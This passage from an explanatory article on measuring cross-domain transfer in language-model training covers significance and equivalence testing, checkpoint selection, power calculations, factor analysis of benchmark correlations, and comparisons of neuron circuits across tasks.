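Results can depend heavily on the starting model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the random seed used in the original training explained 90 percent of the variation in how well fine-tuned models generalised. That figure is probably inflated, because the experiment used seven starting models chosen to cover the full range of outcomes. But among 43 starting models picked at random, the original training seed still mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

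Hu and colleagues' own test compares the numbers of right and wrong answers before and after training within each benchmark, then combines the benchmarks. Because they asked each AIME 2024 question 16 times, the 30 questions count as 480 answers, nearly as many as the 500 in MATH-500. The test also does not account for both models answering the same questions.

By this test, 31 of the 36 changes in their table are significant. Outside the training domains, six models got significantly better and ten got significantly worse. The test can provide evidence that a particular model's scores on these benchmarks changed by more than luck in its answers would explain. But it counts repeated attempts as separate questions, so it understates the uncertainty about whether the change would hold on new questions. It also can't show what reinforcement learning would do to another model. Their controlled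 experiment has a similar limit, because they trained only one copy on each domain.

This doesn't mean that training helps equally everywhere. The comparison of published models is just too noisy to settle the matter.

### Significant in one domain but not in another

Suppose maths training raises the maths score by six points with a standard error of two, and the law score by four points with a standard error of three. The maths gain is significant and the law gain isn't. It's tempting to conclude that the training helped with maths more than law, but the gains differ by only two points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is

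$$\sqrt{2^2+3^2} = 3.6$$

so there is almost no evidence of a difference. To test it directly, the researcher should subtract the law gain from the maths gain within each training run, then calculate the average and standard error of those differences across runs. This also allows for any luck that affects both scores. The size of the difference still depends on the scale she uses for the gains.

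Hu and colleagues rely partly on the flawed comparison when they stress that none of their three single-domain models improved significantly outside its own domain. They have better evidence for the maths and code models, which improved significantly in their own domains and got significantly worse elsewhere. For the model trained on general knowledge, the lack of a significant gain elsewhere is weak evidence about whether anything transferred.

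The same mistake is possible with an active control. If maths training raises the law score significantly and irrelevant training doesn't, the researcher still has to compare the two trained copies with each other.

### Showing that nothing much transferred

A precise experiment can show that transfer is too small to matter, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero. Before seeing the results, the researcher has to choose the smallest effect she cares about. She might choose three points, for example, if a smaller change wouldn't affect whether a law firm used the model.

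She can then run an equivalence test, which consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a gain of three points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a loss that large. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent interval, which extends about 1.64 standard errors on either side of the result, lies entirely between −3 and +3.

| Change in law score | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
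|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Any effect is smaller than three points |
| +0.5 | 3.0 | −4.4 to 5.4 | Too uncertain to say |
| +1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 2.2 | A real gain, but smaller than three points |

The first two results have the same change in score, and neither is significant. Only the first supports a claim of no meaningful transfer.

The test is inconclusive for Hu and colleagues' published models. Scores outside the training domains changed by an average of −2.4 points across the 12 starting models, with a 90 percent interval from −8.4 to 3.6. The data can't rule out a useful gain, let alone a substantial loss.

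A researcher who claims only that training doesn't help needs just the upper limit, because a loss wouldn't contradict her claim. Here the upper limit is 3.6, which is slightly too high to rule out a three-point gain. If she had wrongly treated all 18 models as independent, the limit would have been 2.1 and she would have ruled out that gain.

### Many comparisons

A transfer grid with six source domains and six target domains has 30 cells that pair different domains. If there were no transfer and the researcher tested each cell at the 5 percent level, she would expect 1.5 false positives. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 79 percent.

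Cells in the same row aren't independent, because they come from the same training runs. A lucky run can raise several target scores together, which looks like broad transfer. The expected number of false positives is still 1.5, but they are more likely to cluster.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a cell would need a result that chance would produce less than 0.17 percent of the time. This makes false positives rare but misses many real effects. A better plan is to name two or three cells in advance as the main test and treat the rest as exploratory. If an unexpected cell stands out, the researcher can repeat that comparison with new training runs and questions.

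### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often report the one that scores highest, which favours lucky scores. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about three points above the average. A researcher who picks the best law score from ten checkpoints, but tests the starting model only once, could therefore see a three-point gain even if no skill transferred.

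When a researcher picks the checkpoint with the highest score and tests it again, its score will probably fall, because the luck that raised its first score is unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Verma describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7 percent on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6 percent on a 500-question sample. The 95 percent margin of error on the small test was about 16 points, so regression to the mean could explain much of the 11-point fall.

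Even with 500 questions each, two evaluations of the checkpoint that Verma ranks best gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that variation due to the choice of prompt or grading model doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. A researcher can measure this variation by repeating the comparison with several prompts.

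The best protection is to decide in advance which checkpoint to test, as *MLToolBench* (2026) does by testing only the final checkpoint of each of three runs. If she doesn't, she can choose the checkpoint using a separate set of maths questions and run the law test only afterwards. She should apply the same rule to the copies trained on irrelevant material.

Regression to the mean can also create gains, even if she doesn't choose between checkpoints. Suppose she tries the starting model on 20 law benchmarks and keeps the five on which it did worst. Some of those scores will be low partly by chance, so they would tend to rise on a second attempt even without training. She should therefore retest the starting model on those five and use only the new scores as the baseline.

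### How much data a three-point transfer needs

The researcher can calculate how large the experiment must be before running it. She wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference in law scores between copies trained on maths and copies trained on irrelevant material, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The standard error of the difference must then be at most 3/2.8, or 1.07 points.

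Miller's example of this calculation gives 969 questions, but it contains a small error. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success rates across questions, which gives a variance of 1/12 for the difference, but he uses 1/9. With the correct variance, the answer is 727. This calculation requires knowing each model's exact chance of success on every question. If each model answers each question once, the researcher needs 3,634 questions. If each model makes 16 attempts at each question, she needs 909.

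These figures leave out luck in training. Verma uses a formula for the number of training runs that treats the questions as fixed:

$$m = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs of each kind, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect. If $\sigma$ is five points and $\Delta$ is three, a researcher would need 44 maths runs and 44 control runs.

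To allow for both kinds of luck, she can combine the two calculations. If every run answers each of $n$ questions once, and the other assumptions are the same as in the corrected version of Miller's example, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{3m}\right)}$$

with $\sigma$ as a fraction, so that two points is 0.02. In this formula, $\sigma$ covers only real differences between the trained models, not luck in their answers. The table gives the number of runs needed of each kind:

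| Variation between runs ($\sigma$) | 1,000 questions | 2,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 points | 37 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 points | 171 | 71 | 52 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low, because a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how much runs vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, but the 95 percent interval for that estimate is 2.3 to 27.7 points. She will need fewer questions if the copies overlap more in which questions they get wrong, which is likely when they share a starting model.

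Most transfer studies are much smaller than this. With three runs of each kind, 2,000 questions and a standard deviation of two points between runs, a researcher could reliably detect transfer only if it were at least about six or seven points.

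## What correlated benchmark scores show

Transfer experiments large enough to detect a three-point gain are expensive, while public leaderboards already list scores for thousands of models. However, scores in two subjects can correlate perfectly with no transfer between them, as the first section's example of three developers showed. So even if the models that do well at maths also do well at law, they may not be using the same reasoning skill for both. To use leaderboard data properly, a researcher needs to know what besides a shared skill can make scores correlate.

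### How factor analysis works

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate because all the tests draw on one general intelligence. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for a table of correlations. Suppose many models take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

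| | Maths | Physics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.72 | | |
| Law | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| History | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If one factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. We can therefore work out the maths loading $\lambda$ from three of the correlations:

$$\lambda_{\text{maths}}^2 = \frac{0.72\times0.63}{0.56} = 0.81$$

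So the maths loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for physics, 0.7 for law and 0.6 for history, and these four loadings reproduce all six correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The average share across the four tests is 57.5 percent.

If the correlation between maths and physics were 0.85 instead of 0.72, one factor would no longer fit the correlations. Maths and physics would seem to share something that law and history lack, and the researcher might add a second factor.

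Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which is similar but is also fitted to variation found in only one test. Its first component would account for 67 percent of the variation in this example, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### The general factor in language models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The methods section on the same page swaps these two figures and gives 15 benchmarks instead of 17.) Whether two benchmarks cover the same subject therefore makes little difference to how well their rankings agree.

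Some of the individual correlations are based on as few as five models. With five models, a rank correlation is statistically significant only if the two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order or exactly the reverse order. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to correlate more, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything.

Haznitrama and colleagues, whose memory test was described earlier, also analysed existing scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks. They found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. One of their own tests, in which the model picks the missing pattern in a grid of nine, may be an exception. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on standard benchmarks. However, they tested just ten models, so the 95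 percent interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that remains after accounting for the general pattern. The first principal component accounted for about half the variation. Models that scored high on the second were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard maths. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was only borderline significant, and many of the scores behind it are estimates because most models had not taken every test. It does fit what outsiders know of Anthropic's priorities. If those priorities produced it, a developer can improve some abilities without improving others equally.

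The number of factors also depends on the researcher's choices. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They added factors until they had accounted for 85 percent of the variation, and they required the factors to be uncorrelated. That requirement can divide one general factor among several narrower ones, so their result contradicts the others less than it seems to.

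### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that models have become more specialised. He grouped models by release date and calculated how much of the variation on four benchmarks the first component accounted for:

| Release period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
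| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is almost uninformative. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still account for about 60 percent of the variation on average, because so few models can differ in only a few ways. Krakauer accepts that this group is too small to confirm a second factor. When he pooled models from all periods, the first component's share stayed above 90 percent.

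The fall from 92 to 80 percent could reflect specialisation, but the benchmarks had also become easier for the models. When most scores are near the maximum, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between models, which lowers the correlations.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the calculation produces a similar figure whether or not there is a trade-off. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like comparing each score with the model's own average. A model can't be above its own average on every benchmark, and with five benchmarks the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25.

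### Safety benchmarks

Benchmark scores don't always produce a strong general factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor accounted for only 47 percent of the variation and fitted poorly. Three factors, which the paper names refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77 percent.

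Refusal strictness is the clearest of the three. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more of everything will score higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third, so averaging the three scores would hide the change.

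The contextual harm factor is less convincing. It rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by searching the answers for particular strings. The factor might therefore reflect the scoring method rather than a kind of safety. Rescoring both benchmarks with a different method would help settle this.

### Why a general factor doesn't prove a general skill

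Suppose that maths skill and legal skill have nothing to do with each other, except that both improve as models get larger. Each score is the sum of a part that depends on size and a part of its own. If the size part has a variance of 3 across models and each separate part has a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{(3+1)(3+1)}} = 0.75$$

If ten unrelated skills all behaved like this, factor analysis would find one factor accounting for 75 percent of the variation, the same share that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The factor would be model size. The amount of training or the developer's budget could have the same effect.

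Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the others. A low correlation would be good evidence for separate abilities, but a high one could still be due to model size. Outsiders also rarely know which tasks are unusual for a model.

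Psychologists have proposed other explanations for the general factor in people. In Thomson's theory, which Krakauer traces to 1916, each test draws on many small mental elements, often called bonds, and two tests correlate because they share some of them. If there were 100 independent, equally important bonds and each test used 75 of them at random, two tests would share about 56 on average, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.75 (56/75). The tests would produce a general factor even though no bond is a general ability. Thomson's theory resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements, but applies to differences between people instead of the effects of practice.

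Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, propose mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other to grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can learn more from reading, which then enlarges the vocabulary further. In a much simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural level $K$ plus half the level of the other:

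$$x_1 = K_1 + \tfrac12 x_2,\qquad x_2 = K_2 + \tfrac12 x_1$$

Solving these gives $x_1 = (4K_1+2K_2)/3$ and $x_2 = (2K_1+4K_2)/3$. If the natural levels are independent and have equal variance, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.8. Language models might develop similarly if, say, better reading helped them learn more from the mathematics in their training text.

These explanations can fit the same table of correlations, but they make different predictions about training:

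| Why maths and law scores correlate | Effect of maths training on law |
|---|---|
| One general ability | Law improves if the training improves that ability |
| Size or budget improves both | No change |
| The tests use overlapping elements | Law improves if the training improves elements it uses |
| The abilities help each other grow | Law improves as the model goes on learning |

In the mutualism example, training that raised $K_1$ by 3 would eventually raise the first ability by 4 and the second by 2. So transfer can occur without a general ability. A training experiment can count against the second explanation, but a gain in law would not show which of the other three is correct.

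### Comparing similar models

The simplest way to reduce the effect of size is to compare models of similar size and date. In the example with unrelated skills, choosing models closer in size might cut the variance due to size from 3 to 1. The correlation would then fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and with models of identical size it would be zero.

The correlation could fall among models of similar size even if the skill were shared, because such models probably differ less in general ability while the random variation in their scores stays the same. A correlation that persists among similar models is therefore more informative than one that disappears. Zhang and colleagues found nearly one-dimensional scores after equal practice, but their models varied widely in size, so the result doesn't show that the correlation would persist among similar models.

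A researcher can also keep all the models and remove the effect of date or size statistically. Krakauer fitted a straight-line trend over time to each of five benchmarks and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent, which suggests that general progress over time explains some, but not most, of the pattern. However, developers often release a small and a large model on the same day, so removing the effect of date leaves much of the effect of size.

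### Modelling size explicitly

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. When Kearns removed the effect of each model's number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size evidently explains part of the correlation, but much of it remains. Some of the remainder could come from differences in training, since two models with the same number of parameters may have learned from very different amounts of text.

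Kearns then compared several factor models. In an ordinary one, a dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. In his preferred version, which includes the size of the AI models and measures scores on a scale similar to log-odds, two large factors accounted for 41 and 36 percent. He concludes that differences in size had made it look as if one factor dominated.

Kearns's own results point to a different cause. When he changed the scale but left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 percent, almost the same as in his preferred version. So the change of scale split the dominant factor. He also allowed the factors to correlate, so the two large ones could still share a general ability.

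Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that the scores contain information that model size does not. For each task, he estimated the factors from the other 18 tasks and used them to predict the scores of the top 20 percent of models. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when he used size alone.

### Bifactor models

A bifactor model gives every question two sources of success: a general factor, and a factor specific to its benchmark. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $g$ is the model's general level, $s$ is its level on whatever is specific to that benchmark, and $d$ is the difficulty of the question, then

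$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_g g + a_s s - d$$

The numbers $a_g$ and $a_s$ measure how strongly the question depends on each factor. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) fitted models of this kind to more than 4,000 leaderboard entries and six benchmarks. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, but changed the factors specific to GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard by only 0.07 and −0.05.

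Hardy and colleagues suggest that larger size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning, but the small numbers behind this suggestion describe only what is left after the general factor accounts for everything the benchmarks share. If larger models reason better and all six benchmarks require reasoning, the improvement will appear in the general factor.

A bifactor model can also fit well without describing real skills. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible models often still fitted well. A model with six independent factors and no general factor predicted held-out answers about as well as the bifactor model, although it reproduced the correlations between questions less accurately. Good predictions alone are therefore weak evidence for a general factor.

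### Counting related models once

Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few starting models. Suppose a leaderboard has 50 versions of a weak model and 50 of a strong one. Any two tests on which the strong model's versions do much better will correlate highly across the 100 entries, but the researcher has in effect compared only two models.

As with Hu and colleagues' published models, a researcher can average the results within each model family or keep only one model from each. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac that cut 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591 by removing redundant ones. A general factor still accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, so near-copies were not its only cause. The remaining models differed in size, which explained about a quarter of the variation in the factor.

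Developers don't always disclose what they built a model from, but a method called PhyloLM infers family relationships from models' outputs. It gives models the same prompts and compares the first four characters they write, much as a biologist compares variants of a gene. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares this earlier method with its own measure of similarity. The two rank pairs of models differently, so the number of separate families may depend on the method.

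### What the correlations are good for

Correlations help identify redundant tests. If two benchmarks rank models in nearly the same order, running both adds little to a comparison of similar models. Maimon and colleagues use their factors to judge whether a new benchmark adds anything, to estimate a new model's strengths from a few tasks, and to choose a model for a particular job. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the safety benchmarks when each question was chosen based on the model's earlier answers. This cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 percent.

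Correlations between benchmark scores can help researchers spot suspicious results. If a model does far better on one benchmark than its other results predict, a researcher should check for leaked questions or heavy practice with the format. If it does far worse, the scoring program may be unable to read its answers.

These predictions work only while new models resemble the old ones, and training on one domain can make them inaccurate. Suppose maths and law scores have a correlation of 0.75 and vary by the same amount. Models that score 20 points above average in maths will then score about 15 points above average in law, on average. But training a model to score 20 points higher in maths may not raise its law score by 15.

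## Comparing the internal mechanisms that different tasks use

Correlations between benchmarks can't show whether a single model uses the same mechanism for contracts as for maths problems. To find out, a researcher has to identify the parts of the model that matter for each task and see whether they are the same.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one word to another, and thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number, called its activation, from the information that reaches it. A circuit is the set of attention heads and neurons that causally contribute to the model's performance on a task.

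### From a pair of questions to a circuit

Suppose the contract-law researcher wants to know which neurons help the model decide whether someone has met a condition. She could proceed as follows:

1. She writes many pairs of questions that differ in one relevant detail. In both versions a contract requires 30 days' notice, but the tenant gives 40 days' notice in the original and 20 in the alternative, so the right answer changes.
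2. She scores every neuron by how much it contributes to the difference between the model's two answers.
3. She keeps the highest-scoring neurons, for example the top 0.1 percent.
4. She repeats this with maths questions and measures how far the two sets overlap.
5. She disables the law neurons while the model answers maths questions, then does the reverse. This is called ablation.

The most direct way to score a neuron is activation patching, which means replacing its activation with the value from the other version and seeing how the answer changes. That is too slow for a model with over a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once:

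$$\text{score}_i = \left(a_i^{\text{original}} - a_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\times\frac{\partial P}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $P$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original question's answer to the alternative's. The last term, the gradient, is the rate at which $P$ changes when the activation changes slightly. Four neurons might score like this:

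| Neuron | Original | Alternative | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neuron A responds to the length of the notice and influences the answer. Neuron C responds more strongly but hardly affects the answer. Neuron B has the largest gradient but is equally active in both versions, so it scores zero. The method would leave out neuron B even if it did something essential, such as keeping the model on the task of checking conditions. A search for general reasoning machinery could therefore easily miss the most general parts.

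The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|S_{\text{law}} \cap S_{\text{maths}}|}{|S_{\text{law}} \cup S_{\text{maths}}|}$$

If two tasks each have four top neurons and share two of them, there are six different neurons and the index is 2/6, or 33 percent. The ablation step is still necessary because the scores are only estimates and a neuron on both lists might matter much more for one task than for the other.

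### Two tasks with most of a circuit in common

This kind of comparison began with *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small early model. In the first, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to name Matthew as the recipient. In the second, it reads the colours of three objects and has to name the colour of one.

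One study compared the attention heads used in two tasks, instead of the neurons. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy a word from the text into the answer. The tasks differ mainly in the heads between these steps. In the name task, "inhibition" heads keep the copying heads from attending to the wrong name, while in the colour task a different group directs the copying heads to the right object. Of the 32 heads that were important for either task, 25 (78 percent) were important for both.

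The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and did not help. GPT-2 got only 49.6 percent of the colour questions right, while random choice among the three colours would give 33 percent. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to work more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. The model already had components that could solve the colour task but did not use them properly, much like the students who knew the fortress story but needed a hint to use it.

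Merullo and colleagues chose these two tasks because they suspected that both involve finding a word in the text and copying it, so the high overlap doesn't mean that any two tasks would have as much in common. They point out that the circuit another group found for comparing two numbers looks fundamentally different.

### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, applied attribution patching to many more tasks. They studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They based these domains on human brain networks.

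For each task, they kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons. The average overlap was 12.9 percent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent between tasks in different domains. Then, while the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's neurons with misleading ones from the alternative version of each question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

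| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages because it supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If every domain counts equally, the loss within a domain is 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Eight of the 20 formal tasks are also closely related, since they are all sums or products in digits or words. Some of the overlap within formal reasoning therefore comes from nearly identical tasks and is weak evidence about whether arithmetic uses the same neurons as logic. For social reasoning, the difference between the two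 kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

Even two tasks in the same domain have only about 23 percent of their top neurons in common (an index of 12.9 percent), while two tasks in different domains have about 6 percent in common (an index of 3.0 percent). In the smallest model, which has 1,311 top neurons per task, that is roughly 300 neurons within a domain and 76 across domains.

### How much overlap chance would produce

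An overlap of 3.0 percent sounds like almost nothing, but chance would produce far less. If two tasks each pick a fraction $q$ of all neurons at random, the expected index is about

$$J_{\text{random}} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

For the top 0.1 percent of neurons, the expected overlap between two random sets is 0.05 percent. The overlap between domains is low compared with the overlap within them, but about 60 times as high as for random sets. In the smallest model, two random sets would share one or two neurons instead of 76.

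This baseline is a little too low, because the top neurons cluster in the middle and later layers. If they were all in the same quarter of the model, the random overlap would be about 0.2 percent. To reach 3.0 percent by chance, they would all have to be within the same 1.7 percent of the model, about one layer out of 60. Han and colleagues found them in many more layers than that, so clustering by layer can't explain the overlap between domains.

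Overlap between the neurons that matter for different tasks could still have a cause other than shared reasoning. Some neurons may influence almost any answer, for instance by making the model more confident, and these would matter for many tasks without contributing to reasoning. A better baseline would include a task that needs no reasoning, such as repeating the last word of a sentence.

Han and colleagues also normalised the overlaps so that every task's overlaps add up to the same total. Normalised percentages can't be compared with the random baseline, but they were used only for a diagram. The 12.9 and 3.0 percent figures are raw overlaps.

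The contrast between domains depends heavily on how many neurons a researcher keeps:

| Neurons kept | Within domains | Between domains | Ratio | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues note that larger sets overlap more by chance, which pulls the ratio towards 1. But subtracting this chance overlap raises the last ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. The most important neurons are fairly specific to a domain, while the many moderately important neurons are much less specific.

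Neurons of moderate importance also affect performance. In one of the Qwen models, giving misleading activations to the top 5 percent of another domain's neurons lowered performance by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the top 0.1 percent. Part of that loss could come from disturbing so many neurons at once, and the same intervention on a random 5 percent would show how much. Reporting only one threshold can make a model look either modular or general, so researchers should report the whole range.

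### Testing whether the grouping reflects reasoning

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical questions mention objects and materials, and social questions mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether similar meanings could explain the overlap.

First, they sorted the tasks into four groups using only the overlap between neurons, and compared these groups with the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grouping the tasks by the meaning of their sentences gave 0.39, and by shared vocabulary, 0.12.

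They also compared pairs of tasks that were equally similar in meaning. Pairs from the same domain still overlapped more, by 0.14 standard deviations when similarity was measured by sentence meaning and by 0.38 to 0.47 with three cruder measures. Similarity in meaning therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, but the sentence-meaning measure explained more of it than the cruder measures did.

Their other control was GPT-2 Small, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, where it mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a question. In this model, tasks from the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. The ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the structure depends on the model being able to solve the tasks and is not a product of the questions.

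The difference is smaller than they suggest. They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker, but on their own standardised measure it is 0.37, compared with 0.68 for the smallest effect in a large model. GPT-2 is also an imprecise control because it has only about 37,000 neurons. The top 0.1 percent is therefore 37 neurons per task, and one more shared neuron raises the overlap by over a percentage point. An early checkpoint of one of the large models, saved before it could solve the tasks, would be a fairer comparison.

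Neither control fully accounts for the form of the questions. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples before the question, so familiarity with that format could explain some of their overlap. The answers also differ between domains. They are often numbers in formal reasoning, words such as "floats" or "sinks" in physical reasoning, and feelings in much of social reasoning. Han and colleagues scored the neurons at the last position before the answer, where many may just help produce the answer word. To rule this out, a researcher could have the model answer every task with A or B.

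Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, came close to doing this. Most of their tasks had the same two possible answers, 1 and 2. The main task was to judge whether a short argument is valid, such as one that starts from "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" and the fact that the desk is pink, and concludes that the desk is cool. (It isn't valid, because the desk could be pink for another reason.)

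Between layers, a model's state is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the fewest dimensions that would preserve the model's judgments after they erased everything else. Two were enough at layer 22 of a Qwen model, and one at layer 21 of a Gemma model. Removing only these dimensions reduced the logic score to about chance but largely spared general knowledge, working memory and multiplication. The result also held for arguments made of invented words.

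This is good evidence that the models represent something about logic separately, but that may be the conclusion about whether an argument is valid rather than the reasoning that leads to it. One dimension holds one number, which is enough to record that an argument is valid but hardly enough to work it out. Both layers are also near the point where a simple program could first tell from the model's state whether the argument was valid. In earlier layers, where the model was probably still processing the argument, it needed more dimensions.

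### The same sum in different formats

Two versions of a task that differ only in wording call for the same reasoning, so they can be used to test whether overlap between circuits is related to performance. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 arithmetic problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They identified the top 1 percent of neurons for each format using pairs of problems with the plus and minus signs swapped.

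| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.5 percent. The formats with more overlap were also the ones the models handled better.

Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian correlation was not significant. With only 13 models, the 95 percent interval for English runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and size might increase both overlap and accuracy, just as it can make unrelated benchmark scores correlate.

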